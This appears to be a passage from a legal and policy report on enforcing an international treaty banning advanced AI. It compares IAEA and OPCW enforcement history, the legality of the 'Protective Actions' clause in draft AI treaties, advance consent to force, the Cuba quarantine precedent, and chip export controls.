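Neither the Statute nor the NPT defines non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, interprets it as a material breach, meaning the violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. Using nuclear material for a weapon or refusing to cooperate with inspectors would qualify. Even if inspectors find no bomb, the standard safeguards agreement lets the Board act when the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons.

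Under the safeguards agreement, the Board "may" report such a case to the Council, but under the Statute it "shall". Carlson argues that the negotiators chose "may" to let the Board act on strong suspicion, not to make reporting optional. In practice, the Board has at least chosen when to report. It waited over four months to report Iran after its 2005 finding, and almost fifteen months after its 2025 finding.

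The Board has also treated similar breaches differently. In 1992 it reported Romania over an undeclared experiment that had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium. The Board considered the breach serious but did not find non-compliance. Carlson attributes South Korea's failure, and a similar one by Egypt, to causes such as poor training and weak oversight. This distinction is reasonable, but it leaves much to the judgment of governments that have allies to protect.

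### What followed the Board's reports

Findlay's study covers the cases up to 2015. In the table, votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Case | Board decision | What the Council did | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | 31–1–3 | It had already ordered disarmament | Disarmed under compulsion after a lost war |
| Romania, June 1992 | No vote | Nothing; the report was for information | A new government had already disclosed the breach |
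| North Korea, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Called on it to comply, without sanctions | Froze its main nuclear sites in 1994 after a deal with the United States |
| North Korea, February 2003 | 31–0–2 | Imposed sanctions only after a nuclear test in 2006 | Built nuclear weapons |
| Libya, March 2004 | Consensus | Welcomed Libya's cooperation | Had already agreed to give up its programme |
| Iran, September 2005 (finding) and February 2006 (report) | 22–1–12, then 27–3–5 | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 | Expanded enrichment, then accepted limits in 2015 |
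| Syria, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Nothing | Refused access to the main site until its government fell |
| Iran, June 2025 (finding) and September 2026 (report) | 19–3–11, then 23–3–8 | The report brought no new sanctions by itself | Announced a new enrichment site and restricted inspectors |

None of these states changed course because of the Board's report alone. Iraq had lost a war, and Romania and Syria had overthrown the rulers responsible. Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months, and their specialists had visited its nuclear sites before the IAEA knew anything about it.

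The Board told the Council about Libya "for information purposes only". Libya wanted to be sure that no Council member would use the report as grounds for an attack, and other governments hoped the mild treatment would encourage Iran to cooperate. The wording did not legally bind the Council, which decides for itself what threatens the peace. Still, an AI treaty body could use the same wording, since a government that finds a forbidden project on its territory is more likely to report it if doing so does not risk an air strike.

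### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea is the clearest example of a state that went through the whole procedure and acquired nuclear weapons anyway. When inspectors first arrived in 1992, they analyzed its declared plutonium and found that its account of when it had produced the material could not be right. In February 1993 the Board demanded access to two more sites. North Korea gave notice on 12 March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it.

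The Council first issued a statement of concern. In May it adopted a resolution that only "called upon" North Korea to comply, because China opposed anything stronger. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. A year later it removed fuel from its reactor in a way that frustrated the inspectors, and the Board imposed one of its few penalties, cutting off all technical aid except medical aid. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA. The country froze its main nuclear sites only after the United States offered it fuel oil and two new reactors, in a deal the agency did not help negotiate.

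The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. North Korea told the inspectors to leave and announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective 11 January 2003. Article X of the NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea argued that it had already given all but one day of this notice in 1993. The treaty's members have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The Board still treated the safeguards agreement as binding and reported North Korea to the Council again in February, but the Council could not agree on a response.

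North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718 under Chapter VII, imposing the first sanctions more than thirteen years after the first report. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in major weapons and in goods for nuclear and missile programmes, and required states to freeze the assets of those involved. It also demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and accept inspection. North Korea did neither and had carried out five more tests by the end of 2017.

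Any AI treaty with an exit clause would face the same problem. A government could import chips and train staff as a member in good standing, then withdraw and keep both. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving does not excuse earlier breaches, but a state that complied until its last day would have committed none, and it would do its later work on agents as a non-party. Drafters could let members buy chips only on condition that they hand them over before leaving, but someone would still have to collect them.

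### Iran and Syria

The best evidence for referral is Iran's case between 2005 and 2015. The Board made its finding in September 2005 but delayed reporting it to the Council while talks continued. When the Board did report it in February 2006, Iran stopped applying an additional agreement that had given inspectors wider access. In July the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions.

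This took almost ten years, and separate American and European sanctions did much of the economic damage, so it is hard to say how much the referral contributed. The referral did at least give other countries a common legal reason to cut trade. Inspectors also kept working in Iran throughout, so negotiators had reliable information about what they were limiting.

Iran's second case has gone worse. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found it in non-compliance, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Iran announced a new enrichment site the same day (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility after*, 2025). Israel, later joined by the United States, began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, before the Board had reported anything to the Council. UN sanctions returned in September 2025 through a separate mechanism. In November the Board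 pressed Iran for information about its enriched uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an arrangement for resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

The Board finally sent its report on 9 September 2026. By then the agency could not verify what had happened to Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. It had estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms before the strikes, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Iran says that its programme is peaceful and that inspectors cannot safely enter because of the attacks. That argument has some merit, but the original finding came before the attacks. A treaty body depends on the accused state to let its inspectors in, and it quickly loses that access once other states use force.

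In 2007, before inspectors had visited the site, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, and Syria cleared away the debris. The agency spent years asking both governments for information before it concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". Russia opposed reporting the case to the Council, arguing that a site that no longer existed could not threaten the peace. The Board voted to report it anyway, and the Council took no action.

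Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024, and its successors took inspectors to the sites. According to a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, these included a reactor similar to North Korea's, a plant that made the reactor's fuel and a place where the fuel had been stored. Al-Monitor's *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026) reported that the Board closed the case in September 2026. The agency's experts had been right, but for thirteen years their finding did not change Syria's behavior.

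Findlay sees growing politicization in the Board's votes, since support for a finding fell from 31 governments over Iraq to 17 over Syria. The votes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 partly reversed the decline. Russia and China voted against the reports on Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2026 and lost both times, whereas in the Security Council either could have used its veto. However, when a majority decides, the accused government can dismiss the result as partisan. Iran's ambassador called the 2026 resolution a "political tool", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

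### The chemical weapons comparison

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and applies the same ban to every member. Article XII goes slightly further than the IAEA Statute. If a state ignores a request to correct a violation, the conference of all members may suspend its rights under the convention. If a violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the conference may also recommend that members take "collective measures" that conform to international law, such as trade restrictions. It must bring especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. A recommendation does not oblige anyone to act or make an unlawful measure lawful, but it would help governments that want to impose sanctions together.

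The OPCW got Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons with the backing of the UN Security Council. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW set a timetable for the removal and destruction of the weapons, and on 27 September the Security Council unanimously made it binding through resolution 2118. The Council also said it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria failed to comply. By June 2014 Syria had handed over the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

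In those weeks, technical experts had a plan, two veto holders had reached an agreement, and there was a threat of force that the Council had never authorized, but these conditions did not last. Syrian forces used chemical weapons again, and the promised measures needed a new vote, which Russia and China blocked in 2017. The OPCW had only its own penalties left. In April 2021 its members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that no member had received this penalty before, and Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes it as largely symbolic.

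Syria regained its rights in July 2026, after its new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, who found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Syria's 2013 declaration had therefore been incomplete, even though inspectors were looking for objects that, unlike copies of an AI model, are bulky, poisonous and hard to move.

### An IAEA for AI

In *We, the Robots?* (2021), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. Countries get the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting limits on its military use. Chesterman's agency would similarly spread the benefits of AI while policing a few prohibitions, including one on systems that people cannot control or contain. A ban on general agents could be one of these prohibitions, though it would cover far more than systems that are already uncontrollable.

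The idea gained prominent supporters in 2023. Sam Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May, and in June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by it. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body did not yet recommend creating an agency, but thought that states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew more serious.

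Two features of the IAEA would transfer well to an AI treaty body. The first is a permanent staff of experts who report to a board whose members have no veto. Without inspectors, the Council would have to rely on accusations from national intelligence services. In 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's Board satellite images of a suspected North Korean waste site. Governors could take the images more seriously because the agency's own plutonium samples supported the same suspicion. An AI inspectorate could similarly check a government's claims about a rival against its own evidence.

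The IAEA can take several steps before a public accusation. Its inspectors first raise a discrepancy with the operator or the national authority, and many cases end there because the cause was a broken instrument or a clerical error. If the matter continues, the Director General can speak to ministers in private. A ban on general AI agents would need a similar procedure for a company that crossed a computing limit by mistake, or whose customer turned a permitted model into an agent. States might also report their own lapses more readily if the first response was a private conversation.

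The IAEA's accounting methods would not transfer to an AI ban. The agency compares the amount of nuclear material a country declares with the amount inspectors measure, and it treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Nuclear work also leaves traces that can outlast an attempt to hide them, such as the uranium particles that inspectors found in Syria after the reactor was gone. An AI model has no fixed quantity, since one copy can become a thousand in an afternoon, and a deleted copy leaves no residue for a laboratory to analyze.

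Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, and MIRI's drafts rely on inspectors keeping track of them. But inspectors can learn from a chip count only how much computing a country could do, not what it is doing. The same chip can run a permitted protein model and, hours later, a forbidden agent, whereas uranium for a power station needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb with it.

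Nuclear safeguards agreements are meant to detect the use of material for weapons or "for purposes unknown", so the agency, as Carlson explains, does not have to prove what the material was for. A treaty on agents might benefit from a similar rule, under which running a large cluster for purposes that the operator cannot account for would be a violation. Operators would then have to keep detailed records and show them to foreign inspectors, and many would object that the records contained trade secrets. The rule would also miss agents running on clusters too small to declare.

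The bargain behind the IAEA would also be hard to repeat. The NPT does not require inspections in the five countries it allows to have nuclear weapons, and the others accepted inspectors partly to get technology they lacked. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, which build the most capable systems and don't need its help. Cutting off chips or narrow AI tools might pressure a country that imports them, but the leading developers could withstand it.

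As of December 2026, no international body can inspect AI projects. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither has the power to enter a data centre. The United States objects to global governance and would presumably also object to an agency with inspectors. Bengio and Amodei requested incident reporting and verification at the Security Council. These are more modest measures than an inspectorate, but an inspectorate would need both before it could accuse anyone.

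An agency could start with those tasks and gain stronger powers later, as the IAEA did. The IAEA began with a limited role in 1957, and from the 1970s the NPT extended its inspections to all the nuclear material of most countries. It got a model agreement for searching more widely for undeclared work only in 1997, after it had missed Iraq's weapons programme. This expansion took forty years, far longer than any computing threshold for AI is likely to stay useful.

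## Can a treaty itself permit force?

The nuclear and chemical treaties leave the use of force to the Security Council, but the two draft AI treaties do not. Article XII of each would let any member state sabotage, seize or bomb a forbidden AI project without approval from the Security Council or even from the treaty's own governing council. If states could create such a right by signing a treaty, a Security Council veto could not block enforcement. Whether a treaty can create this right depends mainly on whether the target state has also signed it.

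### What Article XII allows

The article is almost word for word the same in both drafts. It states that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every party, cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". The next paragraph "authorizes" Protective Actions. If self-defence covers AI development, which is doubtful, states already have the right to take these actions and need no authorization; otherwise, the treaty has to create that right. MIRI's summary of the November 2025 draft has the same ambiguity, saying in one place that the agreement "acknowledges the right of states" to mount such operations and in another that it authorizes them.

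Any single party may act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or private group is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to. Neither draft defines credible evidence, and the acting state judges the evidence itself. The breach can involve undeclared chips, blocked inspections or forbidden research, even without a large training run, so long as the aim is superintelligence. The target may be a non-party, although it is hard to see how a state could be "in violation" of articles it never accepted.

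The drafts waive the usual milder steps, such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A training run that might finish within weeks is time-sensitive almost by definition. A state that appeals to the Council need not wait for an answer, and the drafts do not cover what happens if the Council refuses.

The limits on an operation are fairly detailed:

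- It must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state must keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, because they prohibit any attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain.
- It may not be a pretext for taking territory or resources or for overthrowing a government, which was the complaint about NATO in Libya. The drafts rule out permanent occupation but not a temporary one.
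- The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, either at the start or as soon as security permits.
- It must stop once the treaty body certifies that the project has ended, once the target has given up or destroyed the chips, or once it decides for itself that the danger has passed.

The treaty's council reviews each operation only afterwards. If it finds that the operation was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can penalize the state that acted.

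Those penalties are in Article XI, which also provides a slower way to deal with a suspected violation. The accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, demand that the party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. But a party may act without a recommendation. Scher and colleagues hope the timetable is fast enough that parties will wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

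Article XV deals with the problem North Korea posed for the NPT when it announced its withdrawal. A state may leave on twelve months' notice, and during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. After leaving, it "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

### Why the drafters wrote the threat down

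Most arms control treaties do not mention the possibility of force. Scher and colleagues chose to mention it because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement, and because a written clause can limit how states use force. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that governments should know in advance that force would follow, so that a miscalculation doesn't make it necessary.

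This is a reasonable argument for clarity, but it assumes that the target can be deterred. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful actors are too attracted by the wealth and power that superintelligence seems to offer to be deterred, so other states would have to defeat their projects. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Soviet Union and the Western powers against Nazi Germany. But those allies were fighting states that had already attacked some of them, so they did not need a treaty to make their use of force lawful.

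As precedents for Article XII, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet (the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, reportedly an American and Israeli operation), the 2025 air strikes on Iran, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that the law allowed them to. In 1998, the United States and Britain relied on old Security Council resolutions, and Russia and China rejected their interpretation of those resolutions. MIRI also cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for explicitly legal military action, but Chapter VII gives that power to the Security Council, not to any group of states that signs a treaty.

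The introduction to the book draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says its writers are "not well-versed in international law". *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion page, says they may have made "some foolish mistakes" and calls the text a starting point.

### Can a party consent in advance?

The best legal argument for Article XII applies to states that have joined the treaty. A government may invite foreign forces onto its territory, and a treaty could serve as that invitation years in advance. But the government will probably object by the time another party acts on it. Three existing agreements raise the same problem.

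| Agreement | What triggers intervention | Who decides | Use against an unwilling government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus, 1960 | Breach of the treaty, which protects the island's independence and constitution | Each guarantor, after consulting the others | Turkey invaded in 1974 |
| ECOWAS protocol, 1999 | Massive human rights abuses, a coup, or a conflict that threatens the region, among others | A council of member states | Troops entered The Gambia in 2017, at the invitation of its newly elected president |
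| African Union Constitutive Act, 2000 | War crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity | The assembly of member states' leaders | None |
| Article XII of the AI drafts | Credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence | Any single party | Not in force |

Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state. Amvane points out that the Union alone decides whether to intervene, since a separate provision covers cases where a government asks for help. Opinio Juris' *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018) still regards any such intervention as consensual, because each member gave the assembly this power by ratifying the treaty. Members "may not like that use of force, but they have consented to it." On that view, a party to the AI treaty would have agreed to the bombing of its own data centre. *The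 end of humanitarian intervention*, by contrast, treats Article 4(h) as presupposing an exception to the general ban on force. The members of one organization could hardly create such an exception alone.

The African Union has never used its power under Article 4(h). In December 2015, during political killings in Burundi, its security council approved a force of 5,000 troops and gave the government four days to accept them. It warned that it would otherwise ask the assembly to invoke the article. Burundi's president promised to fight the troops as invaders, and the assembly decided not to send them without his agreement, even though Burundi had signed the treaty that gives the union this power.

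ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, has gone further. In January 2017, Yahya Jammeh refused to step down as president of The Gambia after losing an election. Troops led by Senegal crossed the border, and Jammeh went into exile two days later. The 1999 ECOWAS protocol might have justified this, but Senegal relied on an appeal from Adama Barrow, the winner of the election. It evidently thought a current invitation was a safer legal basis than a clause signed eighteen years earlier. An operation to enforce an AI ban could seldom rely on such an invitation, because there would rarely be a rival president to issue one.

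After military officers seized power in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS gave them a week to restore the president and threatened force if they refused, but it never invaded. Mali and Burkina Faso, which were also under military rule, said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. In January 2024, all three countries announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. Members may therefore respond to an enforcement clause by leaving the treaty, and a state that left an AI treaty would no longer be subject to its inspections.

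Cyprus is the closest match to Article XII, because the Treaty of Guarantee let a single state act. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the island's independence and constitution. Article IV of the treaty, quoted in Kareklas's *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, required them to consult each other about any breach. If they could not act together, each kept a right to "take action with the sole aim of" restoring the arrangements the treaty had created. In July 1974, a coup backed by the military government in Greece overthrew President Makarios. Turkey consulted Britain, which declined to join, and invaded five days after the coup. Turkey claimed that the treaty gave it the right to use armed force, according to *Cyprus and the Rule of Law* (2024).

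Lawyers still disagree about whether "action" in Article IV included military action. Cyprus told the Security Council in 1964 that it did not, and the Council never ruled on the question. Article XII would avoid this dispute because it explicitly names military action, but it would not necessarily prevent a similar occupation. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkey launched a second offensive in August and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. Turkey stayed despite the words "sole aim" in Article IV, and Article XII relies on similar wording.

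### Withdrawal and peremptory rules

Consent in a treaty raises two further questions: whether a government can take it back, and whether it could validly give it.

A government that has invited foreign troops can normally tell them to leave. In 2005, the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could have withdrawn its consent to Ugandan troops at any time, without formalities. Supporters of advance consent reply that a treaty is a binding promise, and that a state can leave it only in the way the treaty provides. Article XV requires a year's notice of withdrawal, so a government that objected on the day of an attack would still be bound. Critics answer that the ban on force protects states from attacks against their will, so only their present will can count. The critics probably have the better argument about air strikes. State practice offers little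 support for using consent clauses to attack a government that objects, and the example of Cyprus is not encouraging.

The second question arises because the prohibition on at least the gravest uses of force is a peremptory rule, one that states cannot set aside by agreement. Aggression is the only use of force on the International Law Commission's 2022 list of such rules, and lawyers disagree about whether lesser uses belong there too. Butchard's *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent* examines how a rule that allows no exceptions can coexist with the recognized exceptions to it, and what limits this places on a state's power to consent.

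One answer is that force used with a state's consent is not force against that state, so the peremptory rule does not apply. Another is that consent only excuses a breach, which would not help here because nothing excuses the breach of a peremptory rule. The first answer explains why it was lawful for troops to enter Mali by invitation. But it is hard to apply when the government objects, because force that destroys its property while its soldiers shoot back certainly looks like force against it.

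Critics of the Cyprus treaty have made the same argument. A legal opinion on the Turkish Foreign Ministry's website describes the claim that the whole treaty is void because Article IV allowed a single state to use force. The claim extends to the whole treaty because, under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory rule when states conclude it, and Article 44 does not allow them to remove the offending clause and keep the rest. If a court found that Article XII conflicted with the ban on force, the limits on AI training and the inspections would also be void.

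Drafters could avoid this by putting the clause on force in a separate protocol. According to its introduction, the book draft's contents would be divided among several treaties anyway. Drafters could also ask states to consent to enforcement that requires no attack. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. Another option is to make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. A state that accepted such a device would be consenting to a specific enforcement measure, and nobody would need to cross its border to carry it out. These methods could not reach chips that the state had hidden.

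### States that stay out or leave

Advance consent cannot justify force against a state that never joined the treaty, since a treaty does not bind outsiders. *Regional Enforcement Action Under the United Nations Charter* (McNeill, 1975) examines this rule for regional organizations. For a non-party, Article XII is only a statement of the parties' intentions. An attack on a non-party's data centre would still need Security Council authorization or a valid claim of self-defence.

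The parties could do much without force. Besides denying chips, MIRI proposes bans on importing AI services developed in non-parties. It wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move to a non-party to continue forbidden work. A state may generally make it a crime for its citizens to do something abroad and arrest them when they return, but it may not send police into another country to arrest them there.

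States that withdraw are a harder case. Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's future obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, as Article XV does. Investment treaties offer some precedent, since many protect existing foreign investments for ten or twenty years after a state withdraws. A similar clause could plausibly keep a former party bound to surrender chips that it had bought on that condition. But accepting air strikes is a far more serious obligation than paying compensation, and a clause that permitted them would also have to overcome every objection to advance consent.

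The Security Council could impose sanctions on North Korea in 2006 because North Korea was a member of the UN, and it could have done so even if North Korea had never joined the NPT. Scher and colleagues misunderstand this source of authority when they cite the sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The precedent supports going to the Council after a withdrawal, but it does not support a power that the remaining parties give themselves.

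### Regional bodies and the Cuba quarantine

Article 52 of the UN Charter allows regional organizations to deal with matters of peace that are suited to regional action. But under Article 53, "no enforcement action shall be taken" by these organizations "without the authorization of the Security Council". The only exception concerned the enemy states of the Second World War. Article 54 also requires the organizations to keep the Council informed.

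An AI treaty led by the United States and China would not obviously be a regional arrangement. If it were one, Article 53 of the UN Charter would require the Security Council's permission to use force against a state without that state's consent. If it were not, Article 53 would not apply, but the general ban on force still would.

The most famous attempt to get around Article 53 came during the Cuban missile crisis. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The US government called this a "quarantine" because a blockade was traditionally an act of war. The Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Americas, met the next day. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, every country voted in favour except Uruguay, whose ambassador had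 no instructions and changed the vote to yes a day later. Cuba had no vote because the OAS had expelled it earlier that year.

Mora (1962), the organization's secretary-general, sent the resolution to the UN in *Letter Dated 23 October 1962 from the Secretary-General*. The resolution demanded the removal of the missiles from Cuba and recommended that members take "all measures, individually and collectively including the use of armed force" to stop further deliveries.

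In September, before anyone had found the missiles, the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, had already concluded that a blockade backed by the OAS could count as enforcement action under Article 53, and would then need a Council vote, which the Soviet Union would veto. *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'* (Colman 2019) describes how Chayes later set these doubts aside and defended the quarantine in public. The government did not formally claim self-defence, even though a Justice Department lawyer had advised in August that international law would allow fairly extreme measures against missile bases. In the same opinion, summarized in the Justice Department's *Authority Under International Law to Take Action*, the lawyer also advised that the United States should go to its collective security organizations first if it had time.

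*Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962), an unsigned memorandum written three days before the blockade was announced, shows why the OAS seemed attractive. Self-defence was hard to argue because there had been no armed attack. It was easier to claim that the United States was acting for a regional organization in an emergency and would promptly seek its approval. The memorandum warned that this claim would be hard to maintain for an assault on Cuba. A blockade was easier to defend because the navy could lift it if the OAS refused approval.

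American lawyers then had to explain why Article 53 did not apply. They argued that the OAS had only recommended action, whereas enforcement required an order that members had to obey. They also argued that the Security Council had implicitly approved the quarantine by debating it without condemning it.

Neither argument is strong. A warship that stops a freighter uses the same force whether its government received an order or a recommendation. If the Council's silence amounted to permission, any permanent member could authorize its own operations by vetoing every resolution against them. The quarantine also stopped ships from the Soviet Union and other countries outside the OAS, and OAS members could not give away those countries' rights on the high seas. Quincy Wright, an American scholar of international law, argued that the United States had violated its duties to respect freedom of the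 seas and to take threats to the UN before acting alone. Most American lawyers who published a view disagreed with him. Allied governments supported the quarantine mainly for political reasons, according to Colman, although Britain cared about the legal argument because it needed support at home.

The Cuban quarantine worked, and other governments backed it despite its legal weakness. That is some encouragement for states that might one day intercept a shipment of AI chips, which, like the quarantine, could be reversed. It gives much less support to destroying a data centre. Article XI of the AI drafts would let the treaty's council "recommend" Protective Actions. The OAS used the same verb, and the council's recommendation would leave the same legal gap.

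Later African practice has challenged Article 53 to some extent. ECOWAS sent troops into Liberia in 1990 without the Security Council's authorization, and the Council later commended its efforts. In 2005, the African Union maintained that the Council could sometimes give its approval afterwards. *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* considers whether enough accepted practice could change the Article's meaning, much as practice changed the effect of a permanent member's abstention, but cautions that consistent practice alone could not change a peremptory rule. Governments would also probably be less tolerant of operations to stop a training run that had not yet harmed anyone than they have been of operations to stop mass killing.

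### What the clause would still achieve

Article XII would change relations among its parties even if it could not make an attack lawful. The parties promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. If the United States and China were both parties, and the United States disabled a laboratory in a country friendly to China, China would already have agreed not to retaliate. The target would find it harder to gather allies. In a crisis between nuclear powers, this promise might matter more than a sound legal argument.

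The word "measured" in the promise is open to dispute, and the council's review would come too late to settle it before a government had to respond. A non-party has made no such promise and would keep its full right of self-defence against an unlawful attack. A party that was itself the target would probably keep that right too.

Article I creates a legal risk even for parties that do not attack anyone, because it requires them to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against development in non-parties. A government that knowingly opens its airspace for an unlawful air strike shares responsibility for the strike under general international law, whatever the AI treaty provides. A hesitant government could refuse to help by arguing that an unlawful measure is not a reasonable one.

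A treaty can authorize most of the measures short of force that its drafters want. States can agree to give up trade rights against one another, accept asset freezes, open their sites to inspectors and surrender chips after a violation, all without conflicting with a peremptory rule. Their consent would cover only what the treaty's wording covers. A government that had accepted Protective Actions against superintelligence would not thereby have accepted them against an ordinary general agent, so a treaty banning agents would have to obtain that consent separately.

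## What may a coalition do without the Council?

A coalition has no legal powers beyond those of its members. The members may do together whatever each may lawfully do alone, and acting together leaves the target with fewer suppliers and banks. These lawful measures include much of what an AI coalition would want to do first. Its members could refuse to sell chips to a country that builds general agents, or refuse entry to its officials and engineers, and they would need neither a Security Council vote nor the target's consent for either measure.

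### Refusing to sell

China is the main target of such refusals today. The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has never licensed the sale of one to China, and since 2023 it has also controlled exports of the best of ASML's older models. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment in July 2023. Each government acts under its own law, and no treaty links the three sets of rules. The usual forum for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so the three governments acted outside it.

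An arrangement this loose can last. During the Cold War the United States and its allies ran CoCom, an informal committee in Paris that agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. It lasted more than forty years without a treaty or any power to punish a member. Some restricted goods still got through. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

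Controls can also loosen when a member's interests change. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing export licences case by case for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, after President Trump said the government would take a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is more powerful than the H100, the chip that MIRI's drafts use to define which clusters states must declare. The American rules were meant to keep China behind, not to stop anyone from building agents. A ban would need controls that members maintain even when they could profit from selling chips.

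China can also deny technology. The Associated Press' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports on China's October plan to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of core technology for AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure, and of some methods for designing stacked AI chips. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

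As it stands, the draft would do little to enforce a ban on agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that it covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through programming interfaces, so a foreign customer could still use an agent that runs on a server in China. But a government that can license these exports can also refuse them to a violator. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in almost every other country or suppress its AI development. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

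Trade law is a minor obstacle to all this. China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organization could not review matters of national security. A Security Council embargo would fit the clause of the WTO's security exception that covers duties under the UN Charter. Without a Council decision, a coalition would have to use another clause, most likely the one for an "emergency in international relations", and a panel might disagree that such an emergency existed. If it did, the losing government could appeal to a body that has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, which would leave the ruling without effect.

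The legal position is weaker when a government tells foreign companies what they may sell. The United States claims control over many chips made abroad with American technology or software. It made a similar claim in 1982, when it ordered European firms not to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community called the order unlawful, several governments told their companies to ignore it, and President Reagan withdrew it within months. An AI coalition would avoid this dispute if each member regulated its own exporters.

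Denial also takes time to work. It does nothing about chips that a country already has, and it gives that country a reason to make its own.

### Countermeasures by states that were not injured

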